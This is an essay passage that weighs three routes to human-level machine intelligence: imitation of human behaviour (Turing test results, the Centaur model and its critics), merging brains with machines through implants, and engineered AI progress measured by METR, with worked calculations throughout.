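Turing's game tests imitation directly. Jones and Bergen ran it with 126 students and 158 people recruited online (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025). Interrogators had five minutes to question a person and a machine at the same time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the most important instructions, which told some models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. With this persona, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time. Without it, the figures fell to 36% and 38%.

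In a replication with 205 new participants, interrogators still could not reliably identify the human, even in longer conversations of fifteen minutes. They chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56%.

A perfect imitation would be judged human half the time, since nobody could tell it from the real person. By that standard, Llama's 56% is a better result than GPT-4.5's 73%. Interrogators evidently detected some difference between GPT-4.5 and people, but they mistook it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. Reversing their verdicts would have correctly identified the machine 73% of the time.

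The test also depends little on intellectual ability. Most interrogators made small talk and tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, won 23% of the time in the original experiments, slightly more than the far more capable GPT-4o. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. The importance of the persona prompt is consistent with his view. Reward training has probably given these models the manner of a helpful assistant, and the prompt brings back a manner they had learned from people's writing.

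### Centaur

A stricter test is whether a model makes the same decisions as people in controlled experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model trained on 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. The tasks included playing slot machines with unknown payouts, memorising lists and steering spaceships in search of treasure. The researchers rewrote each person's session as text and trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the choices. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to only 0.15% of the total. Training took about five days on one chip.

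The researchers left a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested how well Centaur predicted those people's choices. They also tested it on experiments that differed from those in training. Each percentage in the table below is the typical probability that a model assigned to the choice a person actually made, calculated from the average penalties in the paper.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialised psychological model |
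|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story (flying carpets for spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 19% | 15% | None available |

On familiar experiments, Llama without fine-tuning did almost as well as models that psychologists had designed for each task. That is good evidence that a model can learn a lot about how people decide from next-word training alone. Centaur did better than both, and its advantage carried over to new stories and new tasks. It also shared some human limitations. In one game, people could learn to predict other people's moves but struggled to predict an artificial player's. Centaur did the same, with 64% accuracy for human players and 35% for the artificial one. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models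 of Human Cognition* (2026) extends the approach to how programmers understand code.

### What the critics found

Centaur's developers took its success as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching human behaviour doesn't show that a model shares human mechanisms, and other critics have looked for cases where the behaviour matches but the mechanisms differ.

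Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment can make it behave in wildly implausible ways. In a news story about their tests, O'Grady (2025) reports that Centaur recalled far more digits than people can and responded with superhuman reaction times. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a real theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall over time, but Centaur could learn to reproduce even those if trained on data that contained them.

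These are serious objections to Centaur as a model of human psychology, but they matter less for building human-level machines, because a machine that remembers more digits than people can might still do human work well.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) bears on both questions. When Centaur predicts a participant's next choice, it is given everything that participant did earlier. Namazova and colleagues instead had it play alone, with only its own earlier choices to go on. In one task, the first of two slot machines paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swapped after 50 rounds. People notice and switch within several rounds. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. Llama without Centaur's extra training switched more convincingly.

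A good predictor could fail like this. For example, if someone repeats their last choice 95% of the time, the rule "same as last time" predicts 95% of their choices, but a player that follows it will never switch. Centaur also made more errors than people on a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning, and a specialised model did better. This failure would also matter in a machine doing intellectual work, which would have to keep going for thousands of steps without a human record to guide it.

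The evidence is mixed, though. The comparison data for the slot machine switch came from a standard learning formula rather than from people. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur alone, on a task where people explore more when they have more turns left. They found that it scored about as well as people (54 points against 53) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at how often Centaur chose the better machine. They found that the number of turns left did not affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's, so similar averages can evidently hide quite different patterns of play.

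Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur continued to predict the participants' actual choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of past choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate choices, without really understanding the task.

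The order to output J is weaker evidence than it looks. The text still showed a participant who often chose something else, so it was reasonable to predict that the person would keep ignoring the order. The result with bare choices is stronger evidence. It suggests that habits of repetition explain some of Centaur's lead over psychological theories, though they cannot explain all of it, since Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text in every comparison.

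Centaur's developers have answered the complaint about explanation but apparently not the later experiments. Marcel Binz, who led the work, agreed in The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet offer a theory of the mind. He sees it as a benchmark for theories and planned to train it on five times as many experiments. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025), the team uses Centaur to find predictable choices that a simple, readable model gets wrong, and a second AI then revises that model. On one decision task, this produced models that predict people's choices about as well as the randomness in those choices allows. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* says the researchers also want to look inside Centaur for patterns that correspond to particular decision processes. Live Science asked the team about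 Liu and Ding's results for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by the time it published.

### Imitating one person

Centaur imitates the participants in psychology experiments as a group, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain little information about how individuals differ. The best-known attempt to imitate individuals is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each interview, using a language model to answer as that person would. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the main result was that the agents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

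The 85% is measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, an agent with that score matches about 68% of them. This is a fair way to score, since no model should have to predict a person better than the person does. But survey answers contain little information. Two hundred questions with four options each carry at most 400 bits, and many of the answers follow from someone's age, education and politics.

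Later work tries to isolate what comes from the individual. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares agents given only a person's demographic details with agents also given some of the person's survey answers, and tests both on attitudes to retirement. Much of the follow-up research focuses less on named individuals and can succeed by imitating types of people. *Conditional Endorsement* uses international survey data to simulate how adults with different skills would judge Canada's AI strategy, and it mentions other researchers who have simulated a society of more than 10,000 agents to study a universal basic income.

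### What a diary leaves out

The diary-trained model that makes up a childhood memory illustrates what Zanichelli and colleagues call an information bottleneck, meaning that training can't recover what the diarist never wrote down. The model can still use what it learned from data about other people, so it might describe a plausible first bicycle. Developers could train it to say that it doesn't know, which would be more honest but no better as imitation, because the diarist does remember.

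A rough sum shows how narrow the bottleneck is even for a complete record of someone's words. Suppose a person speaks and writes 20,000 words a day for 70 years:

- Words: 20,000 × 365 × 70 ≈ 510 million
- Plain text at 6 bytes per word: about 3 gigabytes
- Synapse data for a human brain model: 1 to 3 petabytes
- Ratio: roughly 300,000 to 1,000,000

Compression would shrink the words about eightfold, and it might shrink the synapse data too.

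A record of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ different brains. If describing a brain takes petabytes, a vast number of different brains could have produced the same lifetime of words, and no training method could identify the right one from those words.

Many brains might think in almost exactly the same way despite having their synapses arranged differently. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so genes can't set each synapse separately. Experience and chance must determine the rest of the wiring, and nobody knows how much of that affects a person's thinking. The language model Llama, with 70 billion parameters, takes up only about 140 gigabytes, yet it can hold a conversation and predict people's choices.

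File sizes can also overstate how useful a record is. At one gigabyte per hour, video of a person's whole waking life would take up about 0.4 petabytes, nearly as much as the synapse data, but most of it would show walls and furniture. A record's usefulness depends on how much it reveals about the person's thoughts, and its size only sets an upper limit on that.

### Adding recordings of the brain

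Brain recordings could widen the bottleneck without anyone having to cut up a brain. Developers would train a model to predict a person's brain activity as well as their behaviour, for example by minimising

total error = behaviour error + λ × brain activity error

where λ sets how much the recordings count. A model that chose the right answer by the wrong route would then pay a penalty if the route showed up in the recordings. This is a middle way between imitation and emulation, because the recordings constrain the inner process but the model does not have to reproduce the brain's parts.

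Functional MRI can record a living person's whole brain by tracking blood flow. With blocks three millimetres across and one scan every two seconds, it gives about 22,000 readings per second. If each reading takes one byte, that is about 10,000 times the information in speech. But the readings are noisy, those from neighbouring blocks are largely redundant, and each one averages over about two million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can record nearly all the individual neurons in a young zebrafish, and about a million at once in a mouse's cortex. They also warn that passive recording is often not enough to determine how a model of a brain should work, and that researchers may have to stimulate particular neurons and see what changes.

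Centaur provides slight evidence that behaviour and brain activity carry overlapping information. Its developers trained it without brain data, but its internal activity predicted MRI scans of 94 people playing a treasure-hunting game better than Llama's did. The benefit was tiny when people read sentences. Such a correlation is still far from copying the brain's processes. Brain recordings can also leave things out, as a diary can. If someone never thinks of a childhood memory in the scanner, the recordings may contain no trace of it.

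### Imitating people in general

The missing childhood memory doesn't matter for human-level machine intelligence. A machine can do a chemist's work without any particular chemist's childhood memories. It needs the knowledge and skills that chemists share, and these appear in many people's records, so somebody else's records usually cover what one person's leave out. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Producing that much text at 20,000 words a day would take over 20,000 people their whole lives. Pooling records captures far more of what people have in common, but almost nothing more of what only one of them knows.

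Some shared abilities, such as handling laboratory equipment or calming an angry customer, are rarely captured in text because people learn them largely by practice. Binz and colleagues point out that their data exclude experiments that can't be expressed in language and are heavily skewed towards participants from rich Western countries. Video and sensor data could fill some of these gaps.

Learning on the job is harder to copy from records. Orr and colleagues stress that Centaur's parameters are fixed after training, whereas a person's brain changes with every day of work. Centaur can adapt to some extent within a session, because it reads the results of earlier choices before predicting the next one. But its developers capped each session at about 32,000 tokens, little more than a day's worth of words at the rate assumed above. A human employee builds on years of experience, so a machine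 that imitates one needs a much longer memory or a way to keep training as it works.

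## The case for merging human brains with machines

A machine that imitates an employee has to acquire the employee's knowledge and keep learning on the job. Merger avoids both problems because it keeps the employee's living brain, which already remembers and learns. Engineers don't have to scan the brain or collect a lifetime of records, but they do have to connect it to a machine well enough for the two to think together. Supporters see today's brain-computer interfaces, which let paralysed people type and move cursors, as early versions of that connection.

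### Why some people want to merge

In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that people will build machines cleverer than themselves unless they destroy themselves first. He expected conflict if humans and machines then became two species that both wanted to be dominant. A merger would put everyone on "one team", which he thought was probably the best outcome available. Otherwise, humanity might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one.)

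Altman used the word "merge" very loosely. He thought merging had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media determine how they feel. He said it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. But a person and a chatbot are separate thinkers, and separate thinkers can be on the same team, so his argument supports cooperation between people and machines at least as strongly as it supports implants.

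Altman has since backed literally merging brains with machines. He co-founded Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors to develop brain-computer interfaces, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. The case for the company is more modest than the one in Altman's essay. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) argues that technology becomes more useful whenever people can express what they want more directly. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that a brain-computer interface is as important as human-level AI because it would help people use the AI to imagine and understand more.

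Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, is more concerned with speed. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he estimated that people communicate at less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. He seems to count each word as one bit. At a more realistic six bits per word, 20,000 words a day comes to 1.4 bits per second, so he was roughly right. He said that for an AI communicating at a trillion bits per second, conversing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". Musk wants to raise the human rate so that people and AI can work together.

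He also suggested that people might contribute will. In his account, the cortex does the brain's planning but spends much of its effort satisfying the limbic system, a simpler set of structures involved in emotion and desire. Phones and computers already serve as a third layer, and AI could become part of that layer and keep serving the limbic system's goals.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil has the most ambitious vision. In 2005 he predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). His 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* kept to those dates and described microscopic robots that would connect the cortex to computers in the cloud. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that hopes to reach the brain with nanoparticles. He regards merging as a continuation of what people have always done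 with technology, which is to "expand how we think" (Fortune, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, 2026).

Between them, Altman, Musk and Kurzweil claim that merging would keep people relevant, that it would keep them in control, and that the combined mind would be better than either part. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

Musk's comparison with a tree is about relevance. A faster link would make a person less tedious to consult, but the AI would have a reason to consult them only if they had something useful to add. Whether they would is a separate dispute.

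Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep collective control of the world unless they merge with machines faster. Musk's picture of the limbic system comes closest to explaining how merging would help, but it is incomplete. The limbic system influences the cortex because the two evolved together, so that hunger and pleasure shape what the cortex learns. A fast connection alone would not create that relationship. Engineers would have to design the AI to pursue what people want, and if they could do that, it could serve people without implants too. An interface that writes into the brain might even weaken human control by giving the AI a way to change what people want. Altman's own examples of the merge so far, such as phones that direct what people do, involve people losing control.

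Kurzweil's claim that the combination of brain and machine would think better matters most for human-level machine intelligence. It is also the hardest to achieve technically, because the machine has to take part in the person's thinking, not just carry out commands faster.

### From spikes to commands

The Neuralink implant is about the size of an American quarter. *The Merge*, a 2026 LIFE article by Vance, describes how a surgeon removed a circle of bone from the skull of Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive the implant. A robot then sewed very fine threads into his motor cortex, the region that plans and controls movement. The threads carry a total of 1,024 electrodes. Each electrode picks up the small voltage changes that nearby neurons produce when they spike, and the implant sends the signals wirelessly to a computer.

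The computer then runs a decoder, a program that turns spikes into commands. In a simple decoder for a cursor, each electrode's spike count gets a weight for horizontal movement and another for vertical movement:

cursor velocity = w₁ × count₁ + w₂ × count₂ + … + constant

If the neurons near electrode 1 fire more when the person tries to move right, w₁ will point to the right. To find the weights, the person watches a moving target and imagines following it, while software adjusts the weights until the decoded movement matches the target's. Newer decoders replace the weighted sum with a neural network, but they still learn from examples like these.

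Decoding speech takes an extra step. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a 68-year-old woman whose disease has made her speech very hard to understand. She is the first participant in a trial of an implant made by the company Paradromics. When she tries to make a "p" sound, her motor cortex still sends the command to her lips, and more than 400 electrodes pick it up. Software identifies phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, and AI then assembles them into likely words and sentences. The AI can correct many mistakes because some sequences of words are much more common than others.

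Calibration doesn't last, however, because electrodes can shift slightly and the activity they record changes with the state of the body. The decoder then applies old weights to signals that no longer mean the same thing. CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that Neuralink's participants averaged about 55 minutes a week recalibrating.

One solution is to keep updating the decoder while the person uses it. Nadine Yehya of the University of California, Davis describes a speech implant that stayed accurate this way. In October 2026 Neuralink announced another solution, software trained on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain recordings, mostly without labels showing what the person was trying to do. By learning which patterns recur, the software can make a drifting signal more stable before it reaches the decoder. According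 to CHIP, some participants now need only about 10 minutes of calibration a week. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a participant could still use a decoder from about 20 months earlier.

### How much information gets out

Researchers often measure cursor control in bits per second. The person sees a grid of N squares and has to select whichever one lights up. The score is

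B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − incorrect) / time

The logarithm measures how much information each selection carries. Picking one of 1,000 squares conveys about 10 bits, and doubling the number of squares adds only one more. Wrong selections count against the score because a person typing would have to delete each mistake. The formula has N − 1 instead of N because one key would have to be the delete key.

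ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* mentions grids of 30 by 30 squares, so N = 900 and log₂(899) ≈ 9.81. Suppose someone makes 72 correct selections and 3 wrong ones in a minute:

B = 9.81 × (72 − 3) / 60 ≈ 11.3 bits per second

On a 6-by-6 grid, the same selections would score only 5.9, because each would give much less information about where the person wanted to go.

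According to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024), Arbaugh scored 4.6 in his first session, which was then a record for a human using a brain implant. Some of the threads pulled out of his brain in the following weeks, and his scores fell sharply, but he reached 8.0 after Neuralink improved the software. In October 2026 the company announced that another participant, P15, had scored 11.32, beating its previous record of 10.39. Neuralink says this is better than most able-bodied people can do. That seems fair as a comparison with the average, since the company's figure for people using a mouse is 8 to 10, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). But ElonX reports a best mouse score of 17.1, so a skilled mouse user can still score much higher than P15.

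Speech implants have improved quickly too. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that one participant in Neuralink's speech trial reached 75 words per minute, slightly more than half the speed of normal conversation, with 5.8% of the words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. An earlier academic implant was slower but more accurate. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) reports that it identified 97.5% of words correctly for Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS and used it for more than 248 hours of conversation over 32 weeks. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Davis published a system with 256 electrodes that aims to restore intonation and expression as well as words.

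Typing is an alternative for people who cannot speak. The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* describes a 2026 study in which two participants attempted finger movements to select keys on a standard keyboard. Each finger had three possible movements, enough for 30 keys. The faster participant typed 110 characters per minute with 1.6% of words wrong, after as few as 30 sentences of calibration. The other participant typed 47 characters per minute.

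Converting the text to bits makes these results easier to compare. English is predictable enough to compress to about six bits per word, or one bit per character.

| Task | Speed | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink cursor record, 2026 | Not applicable | 11 |
| Neuralink speech trial, one participant, 2026 | 75 words per minute | 7.5 |
| Harrell's speech implant, 2024 | 32 words per minute | 3 |
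| Typing by attempted finger movements, 2026 | 110 characters per minute | 2 |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | Not applicable | 8 to 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | 140 words per minute | 14 |

(The figures for text ignore errors.)

The best implants now convey roughly as much information as a healthy person's hand, and about half as much as their voice. This is an enormous improvement for someone who is paralysed, but for the purpose of merging brains with machines, it only replaces channels that most people already have.

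In 2024, Musk said that the rate might reach a million bits per second in five years. Neuralink's best published score rose from 8.0 to 11.32 between May 2024 and October 2026, an increase of 42%. At that pace, reaching a million would take about 80 years. The pace could change if implants get many more electrodes, but current decoders read attempted movements, so they can go no faster than people can attempt to move or speak. On 30 October 2026, Musk predicted that output would greatly exceed the fastest human speech or typing within a few years. Matching ordinary speech by then is quite plausible. Greatly exceeding it would require a decoder that picks up thoughts before they become words. It would also require a person to produce thoughts that fast, which some researchers doubt is possible.

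Paradromics reports a much higher rate, over 200 bits per second, but it measured this in sheep listening to tones. The rate reflects how much the implant can reveal about what an animal is hearing. The sheep did not have to choose and send a message, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a person could communicate.

Neuralink's engineers have also connected the implant to an AI agent. According to El Español, a participant in the speech trial can use it to give tasks to Musk's AI, Grok, which carries them out on the computer. This is more like giving spoken instructions to a phone than merging with a machine. The participant controls the implant, the AI runs elsewhere, and the participant would still know what they wanted done if somebody switched Grok off.

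### Why writing is harder than reading

A participating device would also have to put information into the brain. Decoders can work from a small sample of neurons because many neurons in the motor cortex respond to the same intended movement. If the decoder makes a small error, the person sees the cursor drift and corrects it.

Writing signals into the brain is harder than reading them out. Current from an electrode spreads through the tissue and can activate any nearby neurons and axons, including some that excite other cells and some that inhibit them. In normal activity, particular neurons fire in a particular order, which is very hard to reproduce with a few electrodes. The current can also damage tissue if it is too strong, and it swamps the signal at any electrode recording at the same time.

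Engineers also have to know which signals to write into the brain. The sensory areas of the cortex help because they contain rough maps. In the touch area, for example, neighbouring places correspond to neighbouring patches of skin. In a *Science* study from January 2025, Giacomo Valle and colleagues used this map in people with paralysis. Activating several electrodes together made participants feel edges on a hand, and activating them in sequence produced a feeling of movement across the skin. These sensations were simple, but the researchers could control their shape and direction.

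Neuralink hopes to restore sight in a similar way with an implant called Blindsight. A camera would record a scene, and electrodes would stimulate the visual cortex in a matching pattern. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports that Neuralink has published results only from monkeys and that no person has received the implant, although Musk had announced a first operation by the end of 2025. Musk has suggested that 10,000 electrodes might produce the equivalent of a million pixels or more, by shaping the electric field between them. Nobody has shown this in a person, and spreading current might well blur neighbouring points.

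The brain can make up for some crudeness in the signals a device sends it. A cochlear implant replaces thousands of sensory cells in the ear with about 20 electrodes, and many users still learn to understand speech. But they get constant feedback, since they can watch people's lips and check whether they understood. It is harder to see how someone would learn to interpret signals for an abstract idea they had never had.

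### Threads, blood vessels, ultrasound and nanoparticles

Threads give the clearest signals because they sit right beside the neurons, but each one covers very little of the brain. According to Core Memory, the electrodes of today's brain-computer interfaces reach only a few millimetres into the brain, and pushing them deeper increases the risk of damage and scarring. Neuralink plans to put implants in several places, which would cover more of the brain but require more surgery.

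Synchron, another company, avoids opening the skull. Its device, the Stentrode, resembles a stent, the mesh tube doctors use to hold arteries open. A doctor passes it through a blood vessel until it lies next to the motor cortex. In Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model*, Synchron's founder, Tom Oxley, says he wants to make brain interfaces as common as stent insertion. The drawback is that the vessel wall separates the electrodes from the neurons, which are further away, so they record the combined activity of many cells. Paradromics says its own data rate is 100 to 200 times Synchron's, which would put Synchron's at only one or two bits per second. But Paradromics is a competitor, and it is comparing its own results in sheep with Synchron's in people.

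Merge Labs intends to use ultrasound, which can pass through many centimetres of tissue. Sumner Norman, one of the founders, told Core Memory that ultrasound can resolve details of about 100 microns. A cube that wide contains about 70 neurons on average, so ultrasound would show the activity of small groups of neurons. Ultrasound alone mostly detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons' activity. The company therefore wants to add engineered proteins that respond when a neuron is active and change how the neuron reflects sound.

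Ultrasound may also be able to write to the brain. The NESS (2025) explains that ultrasound can make a neuron fire or stop it from firing by acting on the ion channels in its membrane, and describes an experiment that affected brain function with about a tenth of the usual intensity.

Getting the proteins into the neurons is probably the hardest part of this plan. Merge Labs hasn't said how it would do this, but Core Memory expects it to use gene therapy. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and producing enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Brain mappers face the same problem with protein barcodes. Merge Labs' first devices might also have to sit on the membrane that surrounds the brain, which would still require surgery.

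Subsense hopes to avoid surgery. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, describes a plan in which people would inhale electrically charged nanoparticles through the nose. Magnetic coils in a cap would use the particles to stimulate neurons in chosen areas or read their activity. The company has raised $27 million and has tested parts of the system, including in mice. The cap it showed journalists was a non-working mock-up.

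| Approach | Reach | Finest detail | Stage of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted threads (Neuralink) | A few millimetres deep, close to the electrodes | Individual neurons or a few together | More than 30 people |
| Device in a blood vessel (Synchron) | Tissue beside suitable vessels | Combined activity of many neurons | Small human trials |
| Ultrasound with engineered proteins (Merge Labs) | Most of the brain | About 100 microns, or 70 neurons | Laboratory research; no complete device |
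| Inhaled nanoparticles (Subsense) | Possibly the whole brain | Unknown | Parts of the system, some in mice |

The methods that might cover the whole brain have the least evidence behind them. Supporters of merger can reasonably reply that only one of these methods has to work, and that some of the underlying biology is very new. Still, the only approach that reads individual neurons in people also requires the most invasive surgery.

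### What a merged mind would require

Most current interfaces connect to brain areas that control movement or speech. To take part in reasoning, a machine would have to connect to the association areas, the large regions of cortex that combine information from the senses, memory and planning. It would also have to read from and write to many of these areas at once, because a single thought can involve several of them.

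There is no reliable estimate of how many neurons this would take. A few hundred are enough to control a cursor because the decoder only has to work out a direction, a speed and when to click. A half-formed argument presumably contains much more information. Millions is a sensible guess, but it could be too high if activity in association areas turns out to be very repetitive.

Neuralink plans to go from about 1,000 electrodes to 3,000. If the number tripled every three years after that, it would take another 16 years or so to pass a million, and a million neurons is about one in 86,000 of those in the brain. Sending the full voltage signal from a million electrodes would take roughly 200 billion bits per second, assuming 20,000 ten-bit readings per second from each. The implant could reduce this to a manageable rate by detecting the spikes itself and sending only the identity of each neuron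 that fired. At 20 bits per spike and one spike per neuron per second, that comes to 20 million bits per second, which home Wi-Fi can handle. The implant would have to detect and send the spikes without warming the brain by more than a degree or so.

The machine and the brain would also need a shared code for thoughts. There is some encouraging evidence that this is possible for movement, which different brains evidently represent in similar ways. In The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, Neuralink describes moving a decoder from one participant to another while keeping 99% of its weights unchanged. The transferred decoder worked better than the second participant's existing one. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) presents a model that was trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans and improved decoding on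 eight tasks.

Thoughts may be harder to decode than intended cursor movements. Engineers calibrating a cursor know where the person is trying to move it, but they can't put a vague idea on a screen and ask someone to think exactly that. If they used words as labels, the interface might only be able to transmit what the person could have said anyway. Synchron plans to train a model directly on unlabeled brain activity. Such a model could find recurring patterns, but someone would still have to work out what those patterns mean to the person.

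Researchers might not need to find the code in advance. People with cochlear implants learn to interpret unfamiliar signals, and a person and an AI might learn to interpret each other's signals too. Each pair could develop its own code over months or years of practice. This seems like the most promising way around the problem, although nobody has tried it with abstract thoughts.

Brain implants must also stay safe for many years. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's trials. Musk had predicted in July 2024 that about 1,000 people would have the implant by 2026. The implant is still experimental, but in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of late-stage study that can support an application to sell a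 device.

In January 2026, Neuralink said that none of its 21 participants had suffered a serious adverse event caused by the device. With so few people, the true risk could still be as high as 13%, because even at that risk there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Ruling out a risk above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 people with no such event. Musk said that Neuralink should consider augmenting healthy people only after thousands of users had worn the implant for years with minimal risk, although he wants to give people with paralysis better than normal communication before then.

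No one has had a Neuralink implant for even three years, and a healthy person who got one at 30 might want to use it for 50 years. Paradromics argues that polymer threads like Neuralink's tend to fail over time as moisture gets in or the layers separate. Paradromics sells a rival design, so it isn't impartial, but Neuralink also lists keeping the threads in place among its priorities. According to Tesla Mag, the signal improved in 18 of the 20 participants after Arbaugh once the company had changed its methods.

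Finally, healthy people would have to want the operation. Someone who can't move or speak has a lot to gain from 11 bits per second, but most people can get nearly as much from a mouse without surgery. An implant for healthy people would therefore have to do something that hands, eyes and ears can't. Neuralink plans to make its operation less invasive by inserting the threads straight through the membrane around the brain. Merge Labs' founders hope to eventually build a device they would choose to use themselves. Blania expects this to take many years and says there is "still a lot of scientific risk".

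## The case that engineered AI arrives before either route

Merging with machines probably needs many more years of work, and emulating a human brain will probably take decades at the present pace. Engineered AI seems much closer to human level. If it gets there first, people may still want emulations and mergers, but neither will be the first route to human-level machine intelligence.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

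The leading AI systems now work as agents that plan a task, use software tools and correct their own mistakes, often for hours without help. They can also do original mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

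METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of its estimates for software tasks. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks of about 30 seconds. The estimate rose to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure could have been anything from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest problems METR had.

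METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used them to test newer models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

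AI does worse at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by reward most easily when a computer can check the answer, and a choice of research direction is much harder to check.

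Agents also succeed less often on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the gap exists because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist may be up to ten times faster.

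Naam is right that the benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work, but the rate of improvement matters more for predicting which route comes first. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. In October, their success rate was 11 points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks. If it fell by another 11 points with the next doubling, they would complete 24% of tasks lasting eight to sixteen hours. By this rough estimate, the length of task that agents complete about a quarter of the time quadrupled in seven months, which is close to METR's trend. Naam finds that the length they complete 80% of the time is growing much more slowly, so agents' ability to do longer tasks may be improving faster than their reliability.

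### The forecast for 2027

The main evidence for a very early date comes from one company, Anthropic. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI in the research.

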